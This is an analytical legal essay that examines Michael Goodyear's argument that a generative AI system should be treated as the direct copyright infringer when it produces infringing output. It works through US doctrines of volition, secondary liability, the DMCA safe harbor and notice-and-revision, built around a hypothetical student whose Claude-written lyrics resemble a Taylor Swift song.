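# Michael Goodyear on who is liable for copyright infringement by generative AI

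## Michael Goodyear's question and the copyright rules behind it

In the fall of 2024, the copyright scholar Michael P. Goodyear published *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The short essay is about who should be liable when a generative AI system produces something that infringes a copyright, and it begins with an invented case. Shane, a 21-year-old student, asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for lyrics to a song for his boyfriend. He sets them to music, sings the song and posts a recording on YouTube, where it gets 100,000 views. He does not realise that the lyrics are similar to those of Taylor Swift's 2008 hit "Love Story".

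Goodyear asks whether Swift's copyright was infringed by Shane, who had asked only for a generic love song, or by Anthropic, which had no interest in Claude copying one. He argues that the law should treat the AI system itself as the direct infringer, and that Shane and Anthropic should be liable only for what they themselves knew, contributed or encouraged. Whether developers may train their systems on copyrighted works without permission is a separate question. It was the subject of over two dozen pending cases when Goodyear wrote and of more than 100 by July 2026, according to Boyle and Jenkins (2026) in *Intellectual Property*, a supplement to their law school casebook.

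Goodyear came to the subject through his work at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, where he represented social media and e-commerce platforms on their liability for what users post, according to Lawfare's *Michael Goodyear* page. The profile at New York University's Engelberg Center, where he was a fellow from 2023 to 2025, lists Meta, Alibaba, eBay and Pinterest among his clients. He was teaching at NYU when the essay came out and is now an associate professor at New York Law School. Companies like his former clients have an obvious interest in rules that base liability on what a company knew. This helps explain why he turns to the platform cases first, but it is not an objection to his argument. *Infringing Information Architectures*, a longer article he later published in the UC Davis Law Review (2025), examines how courts and Congress have dealt with claims that the providers of such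 systems should be liable for their users' infringements.

### Direct infringement and what it costs

A US copyright gives its owner exclusive rights over a work, including the rights to reproduce it, perform it and make derivative works from it. Anyone else who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless a defence such as fair use applies. The definition of infringement in section 501(a) of the Copyright Act, part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, has no requirement of knowledge or intent, so Shane's good faith is no defence. He is an infringer if he did the copying and the likeness to "Love Story" is close enough.

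Goodyear's argument concerns the second "if." Courts require "volition," meaning that the direct infringer must be the one who caused the copying, and Goodyear bases his case for naming the AI system on this requirement.

Shane's story contains several acts, however, which Goodyear does not separate. Claude generated the lyrics, and Shane then sang them, recorded them and put the recording online. The later acts look like Shane's own, and copyright law applies straightforwardly to a person who records and publishes someone else's words. The hard question is who is liable for the first act, when the lyrics appeared on his screen.

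The infringer's state of mind does affect the damages. A copyright owner can claim either actual damages plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Under section 504(c), a court ordinarily sets statutory damages between $750 and $30,000. It may award up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that he was not aware of infringing and had no reason to believe that he was. These amounts are for each work, however many times the defendant copied it, so 100,000 views of Shane's song would still mean a single award for "Love Story".

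The $200 figure also confirms the reading of section 501(a), since Congress would have had no reason to set a reduced award for innocent infringers if they were not liable at all. The Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, explains the provision the same way and adds that the reduction is not available when the work carries a proper copyright notice. Commercial recordings and sheet music usually carry one, so Shane might not get the reduction.

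When Goodyear writes in the essay that infringers "can be liable for damages up to $150,000", he is giving the ceiling for wilful infringement. Shane, as Goodyear describes him, did nothing wilfully, so his ceiling for statutory damages is $30,000. He could owe tens of thousands of dollars, as Goodyear writes, but only in the upper part of the ordinary range, and a court seems unlikely to award that much against a student who wrote his boyfriend a song. The abstract of Goodyear's 2025 article makes a similar mistake in citing "up to $150,000 in damages per infringement", since statutory damages are set per work and that maximum applies only to wilful cases.

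The correction barely weakens the argument. For a company whose system had reproduced 10,000 registered songs, even the minimum of $750 per song would come to $7.5 million.

### Liability for someone else's infringement

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for an infringement that another person committed. Judges developed this kind of liability, called secondary liability, from the common law. An early example is the 1911 case of *Kalem v. Harper Brothers*, in which a film company made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur* and sold it to dealers, who arranged the showings. The company had advertised the showings, and the Supreme Court held it liable.

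When Goodyear wrote, lawyers commonly spoke of three kinds of secondary liability. Contributory infringement, as the federal appeals courts defined it, meant knowing about an infringement and causing or materially contributing to it. Inducement meant actively encouraging others to infringe. Vicarious liability falls on someone who has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it, even without knowing about it. A shop owner who takes a cut from a stall selling pirated records on the premises might be liable in this way.

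The line between the first two was never very clear. Many, including Boyle and Jenkins, considered inducement a separate, third kind until the Supreme Court placed it under contributory infringement in *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026) and narrowed that category.

All secondary liability still requires direct infringement by someone. This is usually easy to establish, because the customer with the pirated file is plainly an infringer. With generative AI it may not be. Suppose a court decides that Shane did not cause the copying, because he did not ask for it, and that Anthropic did not cause it either, because it only ran a general-purpose system. Then nobody has directly infringed by generating the lyrics, so nobody can be secondarily liable for it, and Swift has no claim against anyone over that act. Goodyear's proposal would close this gap by treating the system as the direct infringer, so that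 a court could go on to ask what Anthropic and Shane knew and did.

An AI system's lack of money would not matter for this purpose, because copyright owners often sue only the company behind the technology rather than the direct infringers. They did so in both Supreme Court cases that shaped this area before 2026.

### Sony and Grokster

The first of them was *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Sony made the Betamax, a home video recorder, and some buyers used it to tape films and programmes that belonged to Universal and Disney. The studios asked for damages and an injunction against the machine, but sought nothing from any Betamax owner. Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, so the studios had to argue that Sony was liable for selling the recorder while having reason to know that some people would use it to infringe.

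The Court rejected this by five votes to four. Surveys from both sides showed that most owners mainly used the machine for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once at a better hour and erasing it. The majority found this lawful partly because many broadcasters did not object, and representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection. Even where the copyright owner did object, time-shifting at home was fair use because the studios had not shown any likely harm. The Court also borrowed a rule from patent law, under which selling an ordinary article of commerce does not make the seller a party to every unlawful use of it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that copying equipment gets the same protection, and that to qualify it "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

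Goodyear's essay relies on this rule without naming the case. His first reason against making providers automatically liable is that the law generally does not hold them liable merely for offering a product or automatic service with "substantial noninfringing uses", unless there is some causation or intent. Generative AI easily passes that test, since most of the love songs Claude writes, for example, do not copy Taylor Swift's.

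But the Sony decision was about contributory infringement, so it doesn't protect a company that infringes directly. People disagree about whether the AI provider is a direct infringer. To address that question, Goodyear needs the separate line of cases on volition.

The facts also differ more than the shared phrase suggests. The Court distinguished the *Ben Hur* case because the film company had supplied the work itself, whereas Betamax owners got their programmes from the studios' own broadcasts. Shane got his lyrics from Claude, and Anthropic runs the system each time he sends a prompt, whereas Sony's dealings with its customers ended with the sale. These differences mean that a court cannot simply carry the rule over to AI, though they do not prove that it would refuse to apply it.

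The second case, *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), concerned companies that wanted people to infringe. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let users copy files directly from one another's computers, without a central server. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works. The companies could not see which files users were copying, or when. The appeals court read *Sony* to mean that the companies were not liable, because their software had lawful uses and they did not know of specific infringements.

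The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. Justice David Souter's opinion focused on what the companies had said and done. Both had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that was then being challenged in court. In one draft advertisement, StreamCast said that Napster would soon charge a fee, if the courts did not shut it down first, and asked readers what they would do to get around it. Neither company had tried to filter out infringing files, and both made their money from advertising, which brought in more as more people used the software. On this evidence the Court adopted the inducement rule, under which anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", and shows that object by clear expression or other affirmative steps, is liable for the resulting infringement even if the device also has lawful uses.

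Souter made clear that knowing customers infringe is not enough for inducement. The advertising income would not have been enough on its own either, and the missing filters counted because they fitted with the other evidence. A developer that promoted its chatbot as a source of free Taylor Swift lyrics would risk liability under *Grokster*, while one that tries to block such requests faces little risk. The rule also requires that somebody infringed. Grokster and StreamCast conceded that most of their users' downloads were infringing, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when the direct infringer is hard to find.

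### The safe harbor for hosted material

Between the two decisions, in 1998, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It contains several safe harbors, which limit an online service's liability if the service meets certain conditions. Section 512(c), the most relevant here, covers material that a service stores at the direction of a user, and Shane's recording on YouTube is a typical case.

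Suppose Swift's music publisher finds the recording. It sends YouTube's designated agent a written notice that identifies the song and the recording and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. YouTube must then remove the recording or disable access to it "expeditiously". If Shane thinks this was a mistake, he can send a counter-notice, and YouTube restores the recording after 10 to 14 business days unless the publisher has sued him by then. If YouTube follows these steps, it owes no damages for hosting the song.

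Section 512 sets further conditions. The service loses its protection if it already knew of the infringement, or of facts that made it apparent, and did not act promptly. It must not earn money directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control, and it needs a policy for terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. But it has no duty to monitor what people upload.

The DMCA procedure protects YouTube but doesn't change Shane's liability. It also fits Anthropic less well, because Claude generated the lyrics rather than storing them for Shane. Goodyear therefore proposes a separate rule for developers, notice-and-revision, which resembles the DMCA procedure but applies to future outputs.

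An online service that ignores a notice of infringement only loses the safe harbor. Under section 512(l), that loss does not count against its other defences, and the copyright owner must still prove direct, contributory or vicarious infringement. Goodyear blurs this point when he writes that online services are liable if they know of a specific infringement and do not remove it. The difference seldom mattered in 2024, because the appeals courts were ready to treat knowledge combined with a failure to act as contributory infringement, but it has mattered a good deal since *Cox v. Sony*.

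## The AI system as the direct infringer

Goodyear applies the volition requirement to the moment when the lyrics appeared on Shane's screen and concludes that Claude directly infringed, but Shane and Anthropic did not. The requirement is not in the Copyright Act. Lower courts developed it from 1995 onwards to deal with online services. According to *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, by the copyright lawyer Robert Clarida (2024), the only Supreme Court opinion to have recognised it by then was a dissent by Justice Antonin Scalia.

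### Volition in Netcom and Cartoon Network

*Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995) concerned an internet provider whose system automatically stored whatever its users posted, including infringing material. Since direct infringement requires no intent, a literal reading of the Act would have made Netcom an infringer each time its computers stored an infringing post. The court rejected that result, holding that even under a strict liability statute there should be "some element of volition or causation". It found no such element in Netcom's conduct, but did not define either term.

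In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), customers of the cable company Cablevision used a remote control to record television programmes, and the recordings were stored on Cablevision's central server. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made these copies, because the volition comes from "the person who actually presses the button", not from whoever makes, maintains or owns the machine. It compared Cablevision to a shopkeeper who lets customers use a photocopier for a fee. The parties had left secondary liability and fair use out of the case, so the court decided only whether Cablevision was a direct infringer.

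### Goodyear's three stages

Goodyear places these cases in the second of three stages in the history of copyright infringement. In the first, which he calls corporeal infringement, a person such as a painter or an author copies by hand, and the infringer is obvious. In mechanical infringement, several people are involved in making a copy with a machine, and courts use volition to decide which of them is the infringer. Goodyear's examples are online posting and Cablevision's recorder, and in both, courts chose the user. The third stage is artificial infringement, his term for infringement carried out through generative AI. He thinks courts should use volition to identify the infringer there too.

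A person or company would still sometimes be the direct infringer. A user causes the infringement by setting out to get an infringing output or by finding a way around the system's safeguards. A developer causes it if, through malice or poor design, its system is almost guaranteed to infringe most of the time. Goodyear expects such cases to be the minority, because most developers try to limit infringing outputs and most users, like Shane, neither want them nor recognise them.

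For everyone else, his argument comes down to four premises:

1. The direct infringer is whoever caused the copying.
2. Usually neither the user nor the developer determines the expression that infringes.
3. The AI system determines it.
4. The law can treat a non-human as a legal person.

If these hold, a court can name the system as the direct infringer.

Goodyear also argues against automatically holding developers or users liable for every infringing output. Such a rule would ignore the precedents that protect products with substantial lawful uses. It would also conflict with the Copyright Office's refusal to register AI output, which rests on the view that neither party controls the expression. The threat of liability could keep new companies out of the market and entrench OpenAI and Meta. It also might not prevent much infringement, because nobody has precise control over a black-box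 system.

The last of these reasons is the weakest. The *Issues in Science and Technology* essay mentions filters on prompts and outputs, and ways of reducing how often a system reproduces its training data. Developers facing automatic liability would presumably spend more on such measures, even if they could never eliminate infringement. The worry about new companies is more plausible, though Goodyear offers no evidence of how serious the problem is. These are reasons for sparing developers and users, but they do not show that Claude is the infringer, which depends on the four premises.

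### The button and the proximate cause

Goodyear describes volition as asking who "willed or caused" the infringement. Those are different questions, and courts disagree about which one they are asking.

In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the federal appeals court for the western states held that volition means proximate cause, the tort term for a cause that carries legal responsibility for the harm, and has nothing to do with willing or choosing. Goranin's *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats it as a doctrine of proximate causation. Two senior judges of the New York court disagreed about this in *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019). John Walker, who had written the *Cartoon Network* opinion, argued that volition and causation are different. Jon Newman thought that courts had been describing causation all along and should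 call it that.

Three years later, in *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), the same court applied the button test literally. William Sagan had acquired a collection of bootleg concert films, chosen which ones to sell, and told his chief technology officer to digitise them and put them online. The court held that he was not a direct infringer, because he had only given instructions and someone else had pressed the button.

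Read literally, the test points to Shane, who typed and sent the prompt. But he did not choose "Love Story" or anything like it. A Cablevision customer who pressed "record" also chose the programme, so the court in *Cartoon Network* did not have to separate pressing the button from choosing the work. *Liability, Authorship, & Symmetrical Causation in AI-Generated Outputs* (2023), a Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts post, finds it unreasonable to call a user the direct cause of infringement for asking for "a cartoon mouse", and Shane's request for a love song was even vaguer.

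Proximate cause is a better guide here, but it doesn't give Goodyear enough support. Clarida explains that a harm can have several legal causes, and anyone who was a substantial factor in it can be liable. Building a system is one of the causes of whatever users do with it, but the builder usually isn't liable because the user's own decision breaks the causal chain. Clarida illustrates this with a 1908 Arkansas case in which a mining company left blasting caps near a school. A ten-year-old took some home, and his parents let him keep them and carry them to school, where they injured a friend. The court held that the company was not liable because the parents' conduct had broken the chain.

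An intervening cause must be independent of the person who started the chain of events. Those parents were independent of the mining company, as Cablevision's customers were of Cablevision. Claude is not independent of Anthropic, which trained it, runs it and can change it. A court that took proximate cause seriously could easily conclude that only Shane's innocent request came between Anthropic's conduct and the lyrics.

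That is close to Clarida's own conclusion. He worries that defendants will soon argue that an AI system pressed the button, leaving "a world of infringement with no direct infringers". He proposes strict liability. In cases involving dynamite or wild animals, courts held the keeper responsible without asking whether the dynamite or the animal had volition.

The comparison is imperfect because tort law reserves this kind of liability for dangerous activities, and writing songs is not dangerous. But copyright liability is strict for everybody, so Clarida needs the comparison only to show that a person can be the legal cause of what an unpredictable thing does. Goranin's approach is more lenient toward developers. He proposes a jury instruction and considers how a developer's precautions might count in the volition analysis. A jury could then decide that a company with good filters had not caused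 the copying. That would spare careful developers, as Goodyear wants, without making Claude a legal person, but it could also leave Swift with no direct infringer.

According to the copyright blog Copyhype, the volition test fits neither tort law nor the Copyright Act. This criticism has become more pressing since *Cox v. Sony*. Without the test, courts would have to start again from the text of the Act to identify a direct infringer.

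### Where the copied words come from

Goodyear's claim that neither developers nor users determine the expression depends heavily on the idea that the system is a black box, whose particular outputs they can neither predict nor explain afterwards. But people often cause things they could not have predicted in detail, and research on memorisation explains fairly clearly how copied text gets into an output.

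*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a model as having memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorisation happens during training, when the model's parameters change in response to the data. If a user's prompt later produces the passage, the output reveals what was already in the model.

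Cooper and Grimmelmann take an example from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Given the opening of a *Times* article about New York taxi medallions, GPT-4 continued it for several paragraphs, with small slips such as "its yellow cabs" for "its signature yellow cabs". OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the system and that ordinary users do not behave this way. That may be a good point about how often copying happens, but it does not explain where the words came from. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the idea that a model is a neutral machine that turns prompts into copies. Unlike a video recorder, a model produces some works more readily than others. Which works it has memorised depends on the choice of training data and how the developer ran the training, and whether those works reach a user depends on the safeguards around the model.

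Their account also describes the unpredictability more precisely. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the system picks one more or less at random, favouring the likelier ones. It repeats this until the output is complete. The same prompt can therefore yield a copied passage on one attempt and something harmless on the next. Nobody can predict which, but a developer can run the prompt many times and count how often copying occurs. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such a model to a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time but undeniably contains it.

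They take no position on who should be liable, but their findings matter for Goodyear's second premise because infringement requires actual copying, not just similarity. If Claude's training data had contained neither "Love Story" nor anything derived from it, a resemblance in Shane's lyrics would be a coincidence, and nobody would have infringed. Unless a user pasted the song into the prompt or the system fetched it from the web, Swift's words must have come from the developer's training data. In *Netcom*, the copied material came from the user who posted the file. Cablevision is a harder comparison, because the company had chosen which channels to carry and the court still thought this too remote from the copying. But its customers then chose which programme to record, whereas Shane didn't choose any work to copy.

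So Anthropic is a stronger candidate for direct infringer than Goodyear allows, at least where the output copies a work nearly word for word. The evidence is weaker in his own example, because he describes Shane's lyrics only as "similar" to Swift's. A model can produce a similar song by combining patterns from thousands of others, without having memorised any of them in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense.

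More than one company may also be a candidate for the direct infringer. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann 2025) describes generative AI as "not just one product from one company", and the business that offers a chatbot may have bought its model from another. Goodyear also writes that many individuals create and launch an AI system. This is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because large companies always act through many people and courts routinely treat the result as the company's conduct.

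### What the authorship cases add

Goodyear also draws support for the second premise from the Copyright Office. He reasons that if a user does not control an AI output enough to be its author, the same lack of control should count when the output infringes. The National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) reports that the Office compares a person who prompts an AI system to one who hires an artist and gives general instructions. It accepts that a user who lacks the control needed for authorship may also lack the volition needed for direct infringement.

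But infringement, unlike authorship, does not require creative control. Someone who photocopies a novel controls none of its expression and is not its author, yet plainly infringes. The hired-artist analogy still gives Shane some help, because the person at the photocopier at least chose the novel. It helps Anthropic much less, because it is about the customer, and a developer influences an output in a different way.

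*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2025, does not strengthen Goodyear's point. Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his computer system as its only author. The court affirmed that copyright requires a human author, as the blog The Illusion of More reported, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Because Thaler had credited the machine with the whole picture, the court did not have to decide how much control a person who writes prompts would need to count as an author. The ruling therefore does not add support for the Copyright Office's view on control.

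The decision may even make Goodyear's proposal harder to defend. If a machine cannot be an "author" under the Act, a court will ask why it can be an infringer. Section 501(a) applies to "anyone" who violates the owner's rights. Although that word sounds broad enough to cover software, Congress said so expressly when it wanted the word to include the states and their agencies, and it has said nothing similar about software.

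### Claude as a legal person

The hired-artist comparison shows why Goodyear's structure is attractive. If Shane hired a painter who copied a Banksy, the painter would be the direct infringer, and a court would ask separately what Shane knew or encouraged. Goodyear puts Claude in the painter's place, which is a problem because the painter is a person.

Goodyear answers that the law already gives legal personhood to "corporations and pet animals". He is right about corporations but wrong about pets, which US law generally treats as property. An owner can leave money in trust for a dog, but a human trustee looks after it, and the dog cannot sue or be sued. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), which Liebesman and Young (2020) cite in *Litigating Against the Artificially Intelligent Infringer*, a federal appeals court held that a macaque had no right to sue under the Copyright Act over photographs it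 had taken of itself. Ships would have been a better example, since admiralty law has long allowed claimants to sue the vessel. His premise still holds, because one good example is enough to show that the law *can* make a non-human a person, though not that it should do so for AI.

Liebesman and Young considered what would happen if a copyright owner tried to sue an AI system. The system may run on servers in several places, so a court would struggle to say where it resides, and it is unclear how anyone would serve it with court papers. It has no money for damages, and an injunction against it would be almost impossible to enforce. If a court instead treated the system as property, the copyright owner could recover no more than the system's value.

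These difficulties mostly don't apply to Goodyear's proposal, since Swift would sue Anthropic and not Claude. But a legal person that never appears in court, owns nothing and owes nothing is a legal person only in a very limited sense.

A law professor at the University of Texas pressed this objection in *AI and Copyright Law* (2025), a set of responses in Issues in Science and Technology. The professor argues that personhood for AI would neither let people pool resources, as corporate personhood does, nor represent interests that others ignore, as personhood for pets would (an example the professor accepts from Goodyear). The professor calls AI personhood "a clever conceptual scarecrow", put up to limit developers to the modest duty of notice-and-revision. The professor would rather debate openly what the law should expect of developers, and favors negligence as the answer.

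I think that this is right about the politics of the idea but incomplete about its legal effect.

The fiction that the AI system is the direct infringer leaves Anthropic less exposed to liability than if Anthropic were the direct infringer, but more exposed than if nobody had directly infringed, because secondary liability requires a direct infringer and the fiction supplies one.

A court could try to assign responsibility without treating the AI system as a legal person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay separate whether an AI system is a legal person from how the law assigns responsibility for what it does. "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target," they write, as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. On that approach, a court could treat Claude's output as the conduct of Anthropic or of Shane, but this leads back to direct liability for one of them, which Goodyear wants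 to avoid. In a note, Ben Anderson instead treats users as the direct infringers and considers when developers are secondarily liable for what those users did. That works well when someone asks Claude for Swift's lyrics, but in Shane's case it would put the blame on the person Goodyear most wants to spare.

### Whether Shane should have checked

The other response in *Issues* came from a clinical associate professor of management and analytics at New York University, who would blame the user. The professor regards AI systems as tools, like photocopiers and word processors, and points out that the law has never held a tool liable for its misuse. The professor says users should check outputs before sharing or selling them, for instance with plagiarism software, and developers could help by adding alerts for outputs that closely resemble protected works. The professor argues that Shane would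 have avoided the infringement with basic diligence.

He probably would have, if the lyrics shared more than a few lines with a famous song. But a photocopier reproduces the page its user puts on the glass, and Shane gave Claude nothing to copy. The check also comes too late, because Goodyear is concerned with the making of the copy, and Claude has already made it by the time Shane has any lyrics to check. Diligence would not be a defence either, since a user who ran every available check and missed the likeness would infringe just as much as one who ran none. The professor's advice is sensible for anyone about to publish, but it does not settle who is liable for generating the lyrics.

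Some users have already accepted the risk by contract. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI's terms require businesses and other organisations to cover its costs from third-party claims over their use of ChatGPT. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, warn that providers can use such terms to decide for themselves who bears liability for infringement while others are still debating it. These terms bind only the people who agree to them. They can determine whether OpenAI or its customer pays, but they cannot stop a copyright owner from suing either.

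### What Shane did with the lyrics

Neither Goodyear nor the two professors apply the volition test separately to the rest of Shane's story. Suppose the lyrics are close enough to "Love Story" to infringe. Singing them to his boyfriend at home is not a public performance, so Swift has no claim over that. But recording the song reproduces the lyrics, and posting it on YouTube offers them to the public. Shane chose to do both. He pressed the button himself, and nobody else's decision came between him and the copy, so he satisfies either version of the volition test.

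Unless Shane has a defence such as fair use, he is a direct infringer, even though he took the words from Claude and acted in good faith. An appeals court held, in a case the National Law Review quotes, that a defendant can infringe by copying from a third party who had copied from the owner. George Harrison infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", although the judge did not believe he had done so deliberately.

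Treating Claude as the infringer would therefore relieve him of responsibility only for the words on his screen. He would still be liable for the recording with 100,000 views, which is more likely to matter to Swift.

Swift also wouldn't need the fiction to pursue Anthropic over the recording. Once Shane has posted it, he is an ordinary human infringer, and she can argue that Anthropic is secondarily liable for his infringement without asking whether Claude is a person. Goodyear's proposal matters most when the user doesn't share the output, as when someone gets a chatbot to reproduce a newspaper article and only reads it.

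## When developers and users should answer for the system

If a court named Claude as the direct infringer, Swift could not collect damages from it. Goodyear's essay in Issues in Science and Technology therefore offers two rules for when a person or company should pay instead. Under the first, a developer is liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Under the second, a developer or a user is liable for inducing the system to infringe. Neither rule made Shane or Anthropic liable when Shane asked for a love song, but Anthropic would have the knowledge the first rule requires once somebody told it about the lyrics.

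### Why Anthropic is not Claude's employer

Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. A delivery company, for example, is liable if its driver drives carelessly while making deliveries, however well it chose and trained the driver. Goodyear cites this rule to show that holding one party liable for another's wrongs is not unusual, but declines to apply it to AI. Everything Claude writes for a customer falls within the work Anthropic built it to do, so the rule would make Anthropic liable for every infringing output, including the first. Naming Claude as the infringer would then do nothing to limit Anthropic's liability. Goodyear instead wants liability to depend on whether the developer or user intended the infringement to happen or continue.

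The essay leaves out vicarious liability, which copyright law developed from the employer's rule. Goodyear (2024) lists it as one of the two types of secondary liability in *Intellectual Property's NFT Gap*, an article about digital collectibles. If Claude were the direct infringer, Swift's lawyers would surely argue that Anthropic controls Claude and earns money from it. They would have more trouble tying that money to the infringement. As Anderson explains in his note, courts ask whether the infringing material draws customers, and people don't subscribe to Claude to get an accidental near-copy of "Love Story". The argument would be stronger against an image generator that people pay for because it draws famous cartoon characters. So a court that accepted Goodyear's fiction could still hold some developers vicariously liable.

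### Inducement by developers and users

Inducement is the easier of Goodyear's two routes to liability to apply to a developer, because the evidence is what the company said and did. In August 2024 a California court let artists pursue an inducement claim against Stability AI over its image model Stable Diffusion, without deciding whether the company was liable. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), the judge thought comments by the company's chief executive could plausibly show an intent to induce infringement.

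The legal basis for holding users liable is less clear. Goodyear treats a user who deliberately bypasses a system's safeguards as a direct infringer, but he also writes that users can be liable for inducing the system to infringe. He doesn't say which applies when the same user fits both descriptions, though the user owes damages either way. Direct infringement is the more natural choice, since encouraging a machine means little more than instructing it.

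Neither label applies to Shane for what appeared on his screen. But in an April 2026 court filing, Anthropic argued that users cause any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Taken literally, that puts Shane in the same position as someone who tricked Claude into reciting Swift's songs.

### Notice-and-revision in Shane's case

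Suppose Swift's publisher finds Shane's recording, learns from him that Claude wrote the words, and writes to Anthropic. Anthropic now knows about a specific infringement. It owes nothing for the lyrics Claude has already generated, but it must take remedial action to stop similar ones, perhaps by adding "Love Story" to a list of texts against which it checks Claude's outputs. If it does nothing and Claude gives another user much the same lyrics, Goodyear would treat Anthropic as having knowingly contributed to that second infringement. (This relies on the broader version of contributory infringement that courts applied before *Cox v. Sony*.)

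A DMCA takedown is narrower than the duty Goodyear proposes. YouTube removes one recording from one address, and if someone else uploads the same song, the publisher sends another notice. Anthropic could delete the lyrics from Shane's chat history, but that would not stop Claude from writing them again. The duty therefore has to cover future outputs, which may differ from the one in the notice.

Anthropic might instead try to rely on the existing safe harbor in Section 512(c), which covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". Anderson thinks a saved output could fit this description, and he cites a 2002 case in which a court analyzed the same provision for a service that fit it poorly. But Swift's complaint would be about generating the lyrics, not storing them, and the required policy against repeat infringers is hard to operate for a chatbot that people can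 use without an account. Anderson concludes that takedown would do little for copyright owners here while giving developers protection they had not earned. Goodyear therefore has good reason to propose something separate.

But Anderson's criticism of takedown also weakens the case for notice-and-revision. A publisher that finds a suspicious song online usually can't tell which system wrote it. Most outputs stay in private chats, where copyright owners will never see them, even though Goodyear's fiction matters most there. Large owners can look for infringing outputs by prompting the chatbot themselves, but a songwriter without a legal department probably won't.

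Something close to notice-and-revision already exists for Claude. Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics, and in January 2025 the court approved an agreement on part of the dispute. Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and apply them to future models. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved ‘guardrails’ in Anthropic AI dispute*, if the guardrails fail, the publishers notify Anthropic, which must investigate promptly and reply in writing, either saying when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it will not.

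That last option separates the agreement from Goodyear's rule, under which a refusal would expose Anthropic to liability for the next similar output. Universal said that the agreement effectively acknowledged the merits of its claims, but under the terms quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024), nothing in the agreement is an admission of liability. The agreement is better evidence that a developer can run such a procedure than that the law requires one. It also came from a lawsuit between a well-funded company and some of the world's largest publishers, so it is little evidence of how the procedure would work for anyone smaller.

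### Goodyear's theory of intent

Goodyear bases the duty to revise on a broader theory, which he develops in *Infringing Information Architectures*. An information architecture is any system for storing and sharing content, from the printing press to TikTok. Goodyear uses the term "architectural infringement claims" for attempts to hold the providers of such systems liable for all their users' infringement, and he dates the first to almost fifty years ago. These claims threaten the whole system rather than one copy. He argues that courts and Congress have responded by refining secondary liability around intent, often without saying so.

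Under Goodyear's definition, a provider intends infringement if, after becoming aware of a particular alleged infringement, it acts or fails to act in a way that is "substantially certain to facilitate or further the infringement", even if it doesn't want anyone to infringe. Tort law has long similarly treated a person who knows that harm is practically certain as intending it. Goodyear's definition is much broader than the purpose that *Grokster* required for inducement.

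The theory fits much of the history. Sony knew that some Betamax owners would infringe but knew of no particular infringement it could stop, whereas a website operator that leaves up a reported file knows which infringement it is helping. But the theory fits vicarious liability badly, because that doctrine doesn't depend on awareness of any particular infringement. An appeals court relied on vicarious liability, among other grounds, when it ruled against Napster in 2001. Intent is therefore at best one of the things courts have considered.

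Applying Goodyear's definition to generative AI takes an extra step. If YouTube ignores a notice, the reported recording stays online and the same infringement continues. If Anthropic ignores a notice about Shane's lyrics, the reported infringement doesn't continue, but a different one may occur in another user's chat. Anthropic can't know whether or when that will happen. Read strictly, the definition doesn't cover Anthropic's inaction, because it doesn't further the particular infringement Anthropic knew about.

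Goodyear could use probability to argue that a developer who ignores a notice intends the next infringement. Suppose Claude produces an infringing version of "Love Story" once in every 100,000 requests for a love song. Any one request will almost certainly be harmless, but over a million requests Anthropic should expect about ten copies, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. If Anthropic leaves the system unchanged, another infringement of the same song is therefore substantially certain. Tort law tends to resist this reasoning when the victim could be anybody. For example, a builder who knows that large projects injure workers does not intend the injuries. The inference is fairer here because the victim is identified and has complained. But it depends on how often the copying occurs. If the rate were one in ten billion, Anthropic could ignore the notice and still lack intent, which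 doesn't match the duty Goodyear describes.

### How similar is too similar

Goodyear says that the developer must prevent "similar infringements", so the scope of that duty depends heavily on what counts as "similar". A near-exact copy of the reported lyrics clearly does. Bracha (2024) argues in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* that copyright has never covered a creator's general style, while an output "substantially similar" to a particular work may infringe. On Bracha's view, Anthropic would not have to stop Claude from writing wistful country-pop about teenagers. Most of the difficult cases fall between near-exact copying and shared style, and Shane's own lyrics seem to be among them.

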